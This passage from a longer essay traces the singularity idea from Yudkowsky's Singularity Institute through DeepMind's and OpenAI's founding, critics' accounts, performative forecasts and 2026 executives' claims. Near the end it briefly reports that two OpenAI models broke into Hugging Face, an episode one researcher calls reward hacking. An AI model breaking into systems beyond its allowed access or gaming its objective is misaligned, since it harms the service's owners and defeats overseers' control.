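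In March 1999 he started a separate mailing list for people who wanted to reach the singularity "as fast as possible". His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, ruled out debate about the singularity itself and restricted the list to practical efforts. A year later, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, he described a Singularitarian as "a friend of the Singularity". This excluded people who expected a singularity but dreaded it, whom the 1991 definition had included.

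### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how institutes like theirs had started and where they had found their first funders. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he argued that AI would be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. He aimed to create at least one mind beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophes, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. In July 2000, he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build such a mind.

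Within eight months, Yudkowsky began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent. He turned to "Friendly AI", which meant designing a machine whose goals would stay good for people as it improved itself. He still expected an intelligence explosion, which made the problem seem urgent because a machine with bad goals might soon become too powerful to correct. The Institute still supported some work on building AI. In 2008, it and Novamente, a company run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gave seed money to an open-source AGI project called OpenCog.

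The Institute remained small. In February 2011 its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, had given $250,000 of that. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month.

Even people who took the Institute seriously doubted its main assumption. In May 2011, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of its donors. In GiveWell's record of the conversation, Karnofsky says he expects people working with computers to surpass unaided people in any field before computers do so alone. He thought this would probably be true of the study of intelligence too. Researchers would then have much better tools for understanding AI before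 anyone built an AGI, and the Institute's work with the tools of 2011 would be irrelevant. This was a good objection to the Institute's plan, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because better tools might also help people build an AGI sooner.

The Institute probably had more influence through its conferences than through its research. It held Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012, the first at Stanford University, and invited speakers who disagreed with it. By 2011 the Summits were making a small profit. Researchers with unfashionable ambitions could meet wealthy people there.

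### Singularity University and Google

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, announced Singularity University in February 2009. It ran a summer programme for graduate students and shorter courses for executives at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, but it was not an accredited university. Google was among its first corporate backers. Its main subject was accelerating change, which executives could find useful without believing that machines would ever redesign themselves. At the end of 2012, Singularity University bought the Summit and the Singularity Institute's name, and the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

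Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012 as a director of engineering, to work on machine learning and language. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, had recruited him. Page held similar views. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that at a party in July 2015 Page told Elon Musk that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines. Page may already have agreed with Kurzweil and hired him partly for that reason, so the hiring does not show that Page learned this view from him. It also does not show that Google had adopted Kurzweil's forecasts, since a company that wanted better search had ordinary reasons to hire an expert on language software.

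### How DeepMind found its investors

Kurzweil's influence on DeepMind, the London AI company founded in 2010, is easier to trace. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, told TIME in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer. After reading it, he estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took the estimate seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003, with a thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence". Legg may have misremembered why he changed careers, but he had publicly given the same 2028 date in 2011. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) also mentions a talk he had recently given on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit, the London neuroscience group where his future co-founder Demis Hassabis worked.

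In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview two days before he spoke at that year's Singularity Summit, Hassabis said he had moved from the narrow AI in his video games to AGI in 2005. He wanted to find out which algorithms the brain uses and write new software based on them. He did not plan to emulate a whole brain, an approach he thought was at least 50 years from producing an AGI. He expected his talk to differ from the others on AGI at the Summit by focusing on the brain's algorithms rather than the neurons and synapses that carry them out.

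Hassabis, Legg and Yudkowsky are listed as speakers at the 2010 Summit. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with introducing them to Thiel. They describe a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where Hassabis noticed a chessboard. Hassabis had been one of the world's best junior players and knew that Thiel loved chess, so he had planned to use the game to approach him. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) also credits his love of chess with helping him get funding. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), at least three times what the Singularity Institute received in a year.

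Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for the meeting for a year, so he must have had Thiel in mind well before the party. The movement gave him access to an investor, not the idea of building AGI. Thiel's motives are harder to judge. Another review of Mallaby's book reports that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Those are an investor's reasons, but he also gave money to the Institute, which could not pay him back. *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class @ Stanford* notes that he also invested in Vicarious, another AGI company.

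Legg disagreed with the Institute about how to make AGI safe. In a 2009 blog post, *Funding safe AGI*, he wrote that the Institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated project aiming for a provably correct design. He thought relying on one such project meant "almost certain failure". He proposed something like a venture capital firm, which would back several teams, drop those that made no progress, and concentrate on safety once a team came close to AGI. DeepMind's founders shared the Institute's belief that AGI was achievable and dangerous, though DeepMind was not the kind of firm Legg had proposed.

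They passed that belief on to Musk. About two years after the party, Hassabis had lunch with him at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis answered that superintelligent machines could follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

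When Google and Facebook tried to buy DeepMind, its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. Their decision to turn down the larger offer is unusually good evidence that they meant what they said about the dangers of AI. However, *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* calls the plan a complete failure, because DeepMind no longer has an oversight committee and Google sells military technology.

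### Bostrom's book and the founding of OpenAI

More recalls in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that Nick Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement before becoming a philosopher at Oxford. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could pursue almost any goal, and that its makers might get only one chance to choose the right goal. The book brought the Singularity Institute's worry to a much larger and more respectable audience.

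At least two of OpenAI's founders read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before they announced the company in December 2015. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post about the threat from superhuman machines, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

Musk already had the fear when he read the book, having heard it from Hassabis about two years earlier. The book may have strengthened his fear and helped him persuade others, but neither man's recommendation shows that he would have acted differently without it. Metz and colleagues do not mention the book, and emphasise Musk's anger at losing influence over DeepMind and his quarrel with Page at the party in July 2015. Page looked forward to a future in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best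 won. When Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist" for favouring human beings. OpenAI grew out of a dinner that Musk had with Altman and several researchers a few weeks later.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, shows that the plan was already forming before the party. It is also better evidence of motive than a book recommendation, because Altman's argument combines the belief that AGI is coming with distrust of Google, while readers of *Superintelligence* could just as easily have concluded that nobody should build it.

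### The singularity as a secular religion

Several critics think the movement's origins explain it better than its arguments do. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had brought the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing into popular science. In both, the present world is badly flawed, a transformation is near, and people will live on in better bodies in a better world, though in the newer version those bodies are machines or simulations. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray placed Kurzweil in a line of people who had looked to science to escape death, including Victorian scientists who attended séances and Bolsheviks who hoped to abolish mortality.

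The journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published in Scientific American, he compares Yudkowsky to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The comparison is a fair warning against believing something because clever people do, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong.

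Kurzweil replies that his forecasts come from data on computing. That is true of his charts of computing prices, but much less true of his hopes for a merger with machines, the part Geraci and Gray find religious. The religious reading helps explain why people spent years on the idea when there was little evidence for it. It also gives us reason to discount the confidence of anyone who badly wants the forecast to be true. But someone who wants to live forever can still be right about how fast AI research will go, and the religious reading doesn't change how strong Chalmers's premises are. Yudkowsky also changed his mind about the most important question, whether the singularity would be good, within a year of founding an institute to hasten it.

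### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a more political account in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that people will spread through space and merge with technology. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and funders, that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their common vision of a technological utopia drives the race to build AGI. On this view, companies that promise safe AGI are part of the same project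 as companies that simply want it soon.

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson took part in the Extropian movement, according to More, who also says that Silicon Valley later gave millions to organisations that grew out of it. Transhumanism also has a documented early connection to eugenics, because Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. It is much harder to show that eugenics influenced the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI half a century later, because they might have wanted to build AGI for its scientific interest, for money or to cure diseases.

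In 2023, James Hughes of the think tank IEET and the researcher Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the thesis to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignored transhumanists on the political left. Membership lists can also make the groups seem more united than they are. The environmental group Globaia, whose map of the thesis is based on Torres's work, lists Thiel as a Rationalist alongside Yudkowsky, but Thiel's funding of Rationalists does not show that he shares their beliefs.

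The people in the bundle disagree about some of the most important questions. More proposed a "Proactionary Principle" to counter the precautionary principle, which he calls disastrous, while Yudkowsky came to believe that survival depends on caution about AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) is a book-length argument about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Hanson thought very unlikely. Karnofsky, an early effective altruist, doubted the Institute's case in 2011. Because of these disputes, it is a mistake to infer what someone thinks about AGI from their membership in one of the seven groups. The disputes don't refute the claim of common ancestry, since people with the same teachers often disagree.

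Gebru and Torres's most practical objection to AGI concerns safety testing. Engineers test a system for safety against the tasks they built it to do, and an AGI has no fixed list of tasks. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems for well-defined purposes. Their objection does not depend on the history of the idea, so a company could accept the advice without having any view on the Extropians. A company that rejects the advice still has to explain how it would test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

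## How visions of the future influence the present

A prediction about technology, unlike one about an eclipse, can affect whether it comes true. Legg took up AI research after reading Kurzweil's forecasts, and this made the forecasts slightly more likely to come true, because one more capable person was working on AI. Scholars who study technology as a social activity have several concepts for predictions that people can help to fulfil, and have recently applied these concepts to AI.

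### Forecasts, hype and imaginaries

People use these terms loosely, but they mean different things:

- A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and we can judge it by whether it turns out to be right.
- Hype is exaggerated promising that creates excitement, often with pressure to act before the opportunity passes.
- A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim set out the idea in 2009, in a study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea.
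- A performative expectation is a forecast that changes behaviour and so affects whether it comes true.

A single statement can be a forecast, hype, part of an imaginary, and performative. Suppose the head of an AI company says that AI will cure most cancers by 2035. This is a forecast because we can check it in 2035. It is hype if the evidence supports much less. If health ministries, universities and the public come to share the hope and plan around it, it becomes part of an imaginary. It is performative if it leads biologists to switch to AI and they find cures sooner as a result. The statement could also make itself less likely to come true. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that if people expect AGI to make the discoveries, they may see no need for governments to fund science.

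In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) explains that the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for the future that people close to a new technology describe with authority. Such a vision is not yet an imaginary, because only a few people hold it. The Extropians had a vision of this kind in the 1990s, though they had little authority outside their mailing list.

### How a promise becomes a commitment

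In 1998, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how engineers' options turn into obligations. Someone presents an option as a promise, others come to treat it as a requirement, and it becomes "a necessity for technologists to work on". *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) uses this account to explain what governments do when they publish AI strategies.

The promise first attracts money and staff. The people who receive the money then make commitments that are hard to reverse, such as ordering chips, putting up buildings and training students in one method. Suppliers and rivals plan around those commitments. By then, withdrawing is expensive even for someone who no longer believes the promise.

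For example, suppose a company plans a $10 billion data centre because it expects a new kind of AI to earn $15 billion there. After spending $8 billion, it lowers its estimate to $3 billion. It would never have started the project on that estimate, but finishing costs only $2 billion more. The company would lose $7 billion overall by finishing and $8 billion by stopping, so it finishes. It now owns a data centre that makes further AI research cheaper, and nobody had to be irrational or dishonest for this to happen.

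Commitments also take resources away from alternatives. O'Sullivan argues in the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that researchers who might have worked on AI that people can understand instead join laboratories that build ever larger language models. The prediction that large models are the future then looks better partly because fewer people are trying anything else. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows what the neglected research would have found.

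Visions of the future do not automatically shape the present. Bareis and Katzenbach note that politicians risk their reputations if they fail to deliver on bold promises, but that lawsuits, public resistance or a change of government can still stop a project. Well-funded projects can also fail. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for general advances in AI that would have military uses. According to the AI Now Institute, the initiative did not achieve even its own goals.

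### Moore's law as a timetable

The best-known example of a performative expectation is Moore's law. In April 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue until 1975. He later called the prediction "a wild extrapolation", according to ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law*. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, according to lecture notes from the University of Southampton. This reduced the predicted growth over ten years from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

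The chip industry gradually turned Moore's forecast into a timetable. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that the industry needed one because it involved organisations that depended on each other but could not fully see each other's plans. Intel had prospered partly by leaving long-range research to companies such as IBM, and other chipmakers came to rely on equipment makers, universities and governments for theirs.

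Companies can use Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip will double every two years, to plan for the same date without revealing their plans to each other. Suppose a chipmaker wants to sell a new chip in four years. The chip will have to hold four times as many components, so each has to be about half as wide, and another company has to build the machine that prints them. The machine has to be ready on time, because the chipmaker can't make the chip without it and nobody is ready to buy the machine early. The industry eventually wrote the law into a joint planning document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

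Mollick (2006) describes a loop in which companies use Moore's law to set production goals, and when they meet the goals, the law looks more reliable. Moore was embarrassed by the term for a long time, but he said he grew more comfortable with it as it became "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry" (Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

The forecast probably had more effect on when each advance came, by helping many companies to be ready at once, than on whether it came at all. Kurzweil's chart of calculating machines shows computing getting cheaper for decades before 1965, so engineers were evidently making progress without a timetable. ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, thinks the industry adopted the target mainly for economic reasons, to keep improving chips at an affordable price. A target also cannot overcome physics. If carmakers agreed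 to double the top speed of their cars every two years, they would fail within a decade.

On his website, The Technium, Kevin Kelly also asks whether a prophecy fulfilled itself, in this case a curve that had pointed to a Moon landing decades before even most enthusiasts expected one. It might have done, but the curve also fitted the launch of Sputnik, which Soviet engineers had prepared in secret, probably without consulting it. One way to test whether a forecast helped to fulfil itself is therefore to find out whether the people who fulfilled it knew about it, as chipmakers clearly did.

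AI has something roughly similar to Moore's law. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger, and Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks that this made AGI more believable. A company can use such a finding to work out how many chips its next model will need. It cannot do that with a promise of AGI by 2030, because progress towards AGI has no agreed unit. A supplier can still build a factory because of the promise, but it cannot check whether the promise is behind schedule, as it could with Moore's law by counting the components on a chip.

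### What studies of AI visions have found

Barkett compared two essays from late 2024 by the heads of rival companies. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from September, is about 1,000 words long. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his, which is about ten times as long, in October. Barkett read both closely for the way they make their case, and found four moves in each:

- The writer first distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei complained that some AI leaders talk like prophets, and went on to predict that AI could double the human lifespan.
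- He presents AI as the next step in history. Altman's sequence runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the "Intelligence Age".
- He admits that there are risks, but the admission changes nothing in the forecast. Altman expects jobs to change and has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
- He describes a future that seems to require companies like his own, without discussing competitors, investors or revenue.

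Barkett argues that Altman and Amodei, as competitors, had good reasons to sound different, so the similarity between their essays must come at least partly from the position their companies occupy, not only from their personalities. Two essays are very little evidence for this, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity. People outside that position have told much the same story. Kurzweil presented accelerating progress as a law of history in 2001, eleven years before he joined Google, so Altman and Amodei may simply be repeating an older idea.

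Bareis and Katzenbach studied the recurring themes in 14 documents from China, France, Germany and the United States, published between 2017 and 2021, and how those themes fit together. Each government presented AI as an inevitable revolution, warned of falling behind other countries, and concluded that leadership was needed. But the governments wanted different things from AI. Germany emphasised manufacturing and ethics, France health and the environment, the United States free markets and American workers, and China social order.

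Bareis and Katzenbach find it inconsistent for governments to call a technology unstoppable and then offer to steer it. This criticism seems too harsh, because a government can believe that other countries will develop AI whatever it does and still have real choices about how to use AI at home. Their more important claim is that governments help bring about the futures they describe by funding them. That is likely, but Bareis and Katzenbach did not trace the spending to find out what governments would have funded otherwise.

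*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps, including the industry's critics: a statement by MIRI on the danger of superintelligence, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that Timnit Gebru founded. The comparison covers how each text describes the future, society, the role of science, and how much control people have. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects abundance, and DAIR expects deepening inequality, but Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its proposed remedy.

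A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist, because the operation could change the outcome. Similarly, MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Neither demand makes sense if the future is fixed. The charge of fatalism fits Andreessen better, since he treats free markets and new technology as the only route to prosperity.

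Belsunces Gonçalves studied how vague promises about AGI attract investment. Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints people. "Deep hype" consists of promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check these promises in the present, so they can attract money for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI: four about the technology itself (what it is, what it would do, when it would arrive and how it would make money) and five about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Venture capitalists tolerate this uncertainty because they look for companies that might grow enormously, and because a vague promise appeals to investors who expect different things from it.

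The concept is useful, but Belsunces Gonçalves does not explain how he chose his examples, and some of them fit badly. He cites Legg's 2028 estimate among the shifting dates that keep AGI just out of reach, but Legg has kept to that date for fifteen years, and it is now close. Belsunces Gonçalves also places an open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in AI development, six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May. The error matters because his argument is about how one event contributed to the next.

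All four studies analyze texts, so they show what people said but not what effect it had. Barkett says so, and Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers. To find out, researchers would have to interview the decision-makers, or compare investors or officials who had encountered the idea with similar ones who had not. Two self-reports offer weak evidence. Legg has explained why he started a doctorate, and Stripe told its investors that it had run its business on the assumption that the singularity had begun. Both accounts connect a belief to a decision, which a close reading of an essay cannot do.

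### Whether inevitability is manufactured

O'Sullivan thinks the industry manufactures the impression that superintelligence is inevitable, and that executives who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them. He points out that for decades people have said human-level AI is five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to justify investing now but too far off for anyone to have to answer for the forecast yet. Journalists repeat the companies' claims, investors and researchers move towards AGI because it seems close, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. Warnings of extinction can also help companies, because a company that says the technology could kill everyone also presents itself as the responsible party to build it.

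The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people would not solve climate change by themselves but AGI might. The Institute objects that people who proposed technical solutions to social problems once had to explain how the solutions would work, but can now leave that to AGI. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers from early 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the researchers were answering a question about one route to AGI, not about whether anyone would reach it.

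A claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but houses do burn down. Scholars who study visions of the future often set aside whether those visions are true. Bareis and Katzenbach quote Vincent Mosco's remark that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". That is a reasonable way to study why people believe something, but a government deciding whether to prepare for an intelligence explosion has to ask whether one is likely. O'Sullivan's point about the receding date is also weaker now that Altman and Musk say the singularity has begun. They may be wrong, but they can no longer defend the claim by placing the event far in the future.

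The critics have a stronger case against the word "inevitable". Suppose five companies could build AGI, and each says that if it stopped, the other four would carry on. Each could be right, but all five could also stop together. AGI is therefore inevitable only as long as each company expects the others to continue, and every company that says they will strengthens that expectation. For example, when Altman proposed OpenAI to Musk, he assumed that people would develop AI anyway. By founding another company to build it, they made that assumption more likely to be true.

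People easily mistake the results of sustained effort for inevitable progress, as they have with Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the trend was inevitable, and that engineers kept it going through hard work and because the market rewarded them. Still, no single company could have ended the trend by giving up, just as no single AI company can end AI progress that way now.

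### How to tell a forecast from promotion

A statement about the future can be both a forecast and promotion. Readers can better judge its value as a forecast by checking whether it gives a date, whether its terms are clear enough for it to be proved wrong, whether the speaker stands to lose anything by making it, and whether the speaker corrects mistakes.

In 1993, Vinge gave a range of dates and described what we would see if he was wrong. Jack Clark gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028. If none can by then, Clark may still have been right to say 60 per cent. We would need many such forecasts from him to check whether about six in ten of those he puts at 60 per cent come true.

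A definition of AGI has to be testable, and it should also measure intellectual ability. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems can generate $100 billion in profits. That is easier to check than most definitions of AGI, but a company could earn the money from a popular product that is worse than a person at most intellectual work, or lose money on a machine that is better than anyone at it.

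Giving something up for a belief is mainly evidence of sincerity. When DeepMind's founders turned down Facebook's larger offer, that was good evidence that they were sincere about the dangers of AGI, but not that they were right. Even a warning that sounds like a confession may not hurt a company, because it also advertises how powerful the product is. The warning is stronger evidence of sincerity if the company then delays a release or accepts a limit that its competitors have not accepted.

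A good forecaster also says when a forecast has failed and what was wrong with it. Moore changed his doubling time in 1975, even though the new figure implied much slower progress for his industry. A forecaster who replaces a missed date with a later one, without mentioning the miss, gives us no reason to trust the new date.

Critics of the industry should meet the same standards. Calling AGI a fiction is also a claim about the future, and critics who make it should be able to say what a machine would have to do to change their minds. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI technically infeasible but names no result that would count against this.

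## How AI companies speak of the singularity

In 2026, leaders of most of the best-known AI companies said that the singularity, AGI or superintelligence had arrived or was close. They meant different things by these words, and several added caveats that rarely appeared in headlines.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Apparent meaning | Proviso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, June 2025 | "The takeoff has started" | Accelerating change | Self-improvement is only "larval" |
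| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, March 2026 | AGI is, in effect, already here | Human-level AI | Later called singularity talk "made up" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, May 2026 | We stand "in the foothills of the singularity" | The approach to a singularity | Today's AI agents are a dress rehearsal |
| Elon Musk, July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear | None |
| Altman, July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Probably accelerating change | Safety and jobs are still serious problems |
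| Jack Clark, Anthropic, October 2026 | "The singularity is here" | AI and science speed each other up | Governments have only a few years to act |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta, November 2026 | "Superintelligence is arriving" | AI far better than people in nearly every field | The path is "not inevitable" |

### Altman's essay and his remark

Altman's remark of July 2026 is easier to understand alongside *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published a year earlier. He begins it by saying that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He then describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The two images conflict, because an exponential curve has no boundary to cross. Altman seems to have used Vinge's image of an unknowable future to describe something much closer to Kurzweil's steady acceleration. He expects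 that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable".

Researchers use AI tools to find insights that help them build better AI. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says it isn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. He concedes that full self-improvement hasn't arrived, but the word "larval" implies that it will, since larvae normally grow into adults. His evidence is that scientists say they are two or three times as productive as before, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

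Altman describes two other loops. In one, revenue from AI pays for more data centres. In the other, people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and the robots then dig the ore, drive the lorries and run the factories that produce more robots. Either loop could make the economy grow very quickly. But copying a robot does not improve it, so neither loop is recursive self-improvement unless some of the output goes into better AI research.

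The essay also makes forecasts that we can check. Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out new insights, and this has held up well. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Shivam reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called it "a big day" once the proof had been checked. Altman says only that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027, which will be hard to prove wrong.

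Altman made the better-known remark in Ti Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), a podcast episode about how to start a company. He recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it. According to Antena 3's *Sam Altman, șeful OpenAI, spune că omenirea a intrat în „singularitatea”*, he did not mention that two of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a break-in the company had disclosed a few days before.

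Van Rooyen quotes Stuart Russell as answering "No, and nor does Altman" when asked whether the singularity had arrived. Russell's reason was that only a month earlier, Altman had said AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a strong objection if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, since AI that might do a fraction of the research in 2028 is not running it in 2026. If Altman meant the gradual process in his essay, he could sincerely believe it had begun, but then he was claiming much less than most listeners would have understood.

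In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports Russell's warning that the race between companies could lead to human extinction. Russell can consistently give this warning and believe that Altman has announced the singularity too early.

### Hassabis, Huang, Musk and Wang

Hassabis's "foothills" is a more cautious image than Altman's event horizon, because people can stay in foothills for a long time or walk back down. His caution comes from his view, given in an interview collected by rkinas, that finding the right scientific question is often much harder than finding the answer, and that it isn't clear whether AI systems can find such questions yet. Evidence from Anthropic's research sessions is consistent with this view, since Claude did much better at experiments that people had set up than at choosing what to study.

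In March, Huang said he believed AGI had, in effect, already arrived, and by the summer he was dismissing talk of the singularity as speculative, according to The Week. These positions may seem contradictory, but someone can believe that AI already matches people without believing that it will improve beyond human control. Both positions also suit a company that sells chips, because customers buy chips for AI that works now, and talk of uncontrollable machines might lead governments to restrict sales.

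Musk has made the boldest claims with the least explanation. Axios notes that he had been saying since January that we were in the singularity. On 22 November he wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). The day before, he had credited superintelligence with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof found with Claude's help, but Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, points out that mathematicians were still checking it. Even a correct proof would not settle whether superintelligence had arrived, because it would be a success in only one domain.

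Wang built a longer argument on the same proof. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis may be the hardest intellectual problem people have ever posed, and that AI research is much less demanding. If AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, he argued, it must be intelligent enough to do AI research, and the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He concluded that AI might soon automate its own research and that progress in many fields could become too fast for people to monitor.

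The remaining obstacles, such as slow training runs, could take a long time to remove. AI research is also difficult in different ways from proving a theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is a precisely stated question, and mathematicians can check a proposed answer line by line, while AI researchers have to decide which questions are worth a month of computing time and often get ambiguous results.

### Objections from researchers

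Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complains that none of the chief executives has defined what he means by the singularity. Marcus seems nearly right. In his essay, Altman describes how the singularity will feel ("wonders become routine") but not how anyone would know whether it had begun. Marcus also points to companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. Such rehiring is good evidence against an economic transformation so far, but not against AI self-improvement inside laboratories.

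Other critics say AI has no purposes of its own. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Business Insider that AI systems "do not want anything" and that people set their objectives. Brian Jackson, who doubted that the Hugging Face break-in proved anything, said that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and could sustain itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge described the break-in as reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

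This is a good account of the break-in, but an intelligence explosion would not require machines with goals of their own. Suppose engineers tell a system to make AI as capable as possible, and it does so, faster with each generation. The goal would still be the engineers', but they might lose track of what the system was doing. Agrawal's point bears more on whether machines would turn against people than on how quickly they could improve.

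Some academics agree with Altman. Yaniv Romano of the Technion in Israel told The Jerusalem Post (*Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?*, 2026) that the singularity might have been reached, because AI can solve mathematical problems that people can't. The newspaper defined the singularity as the moment when AI gets better results than people. A calculator would meet that definition for arithmetic, so Romano and Russell may differ over the definition rather than the facts.

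### Different companies, different futures

Under Altman's plan, developers should first solve the "alignment problem", by which he means making sure that AI systems learn and do what people collectively want in the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. According to Gameblog's *J'ai attendu ça toute ma vie*, he contrasted AI "in the hands of the people" on the podcast with a future in which a single model becomes a "machine god", which he found terrifying. Gameblog took his criticism of rivals who stress the risks as a reference to Anthropic.

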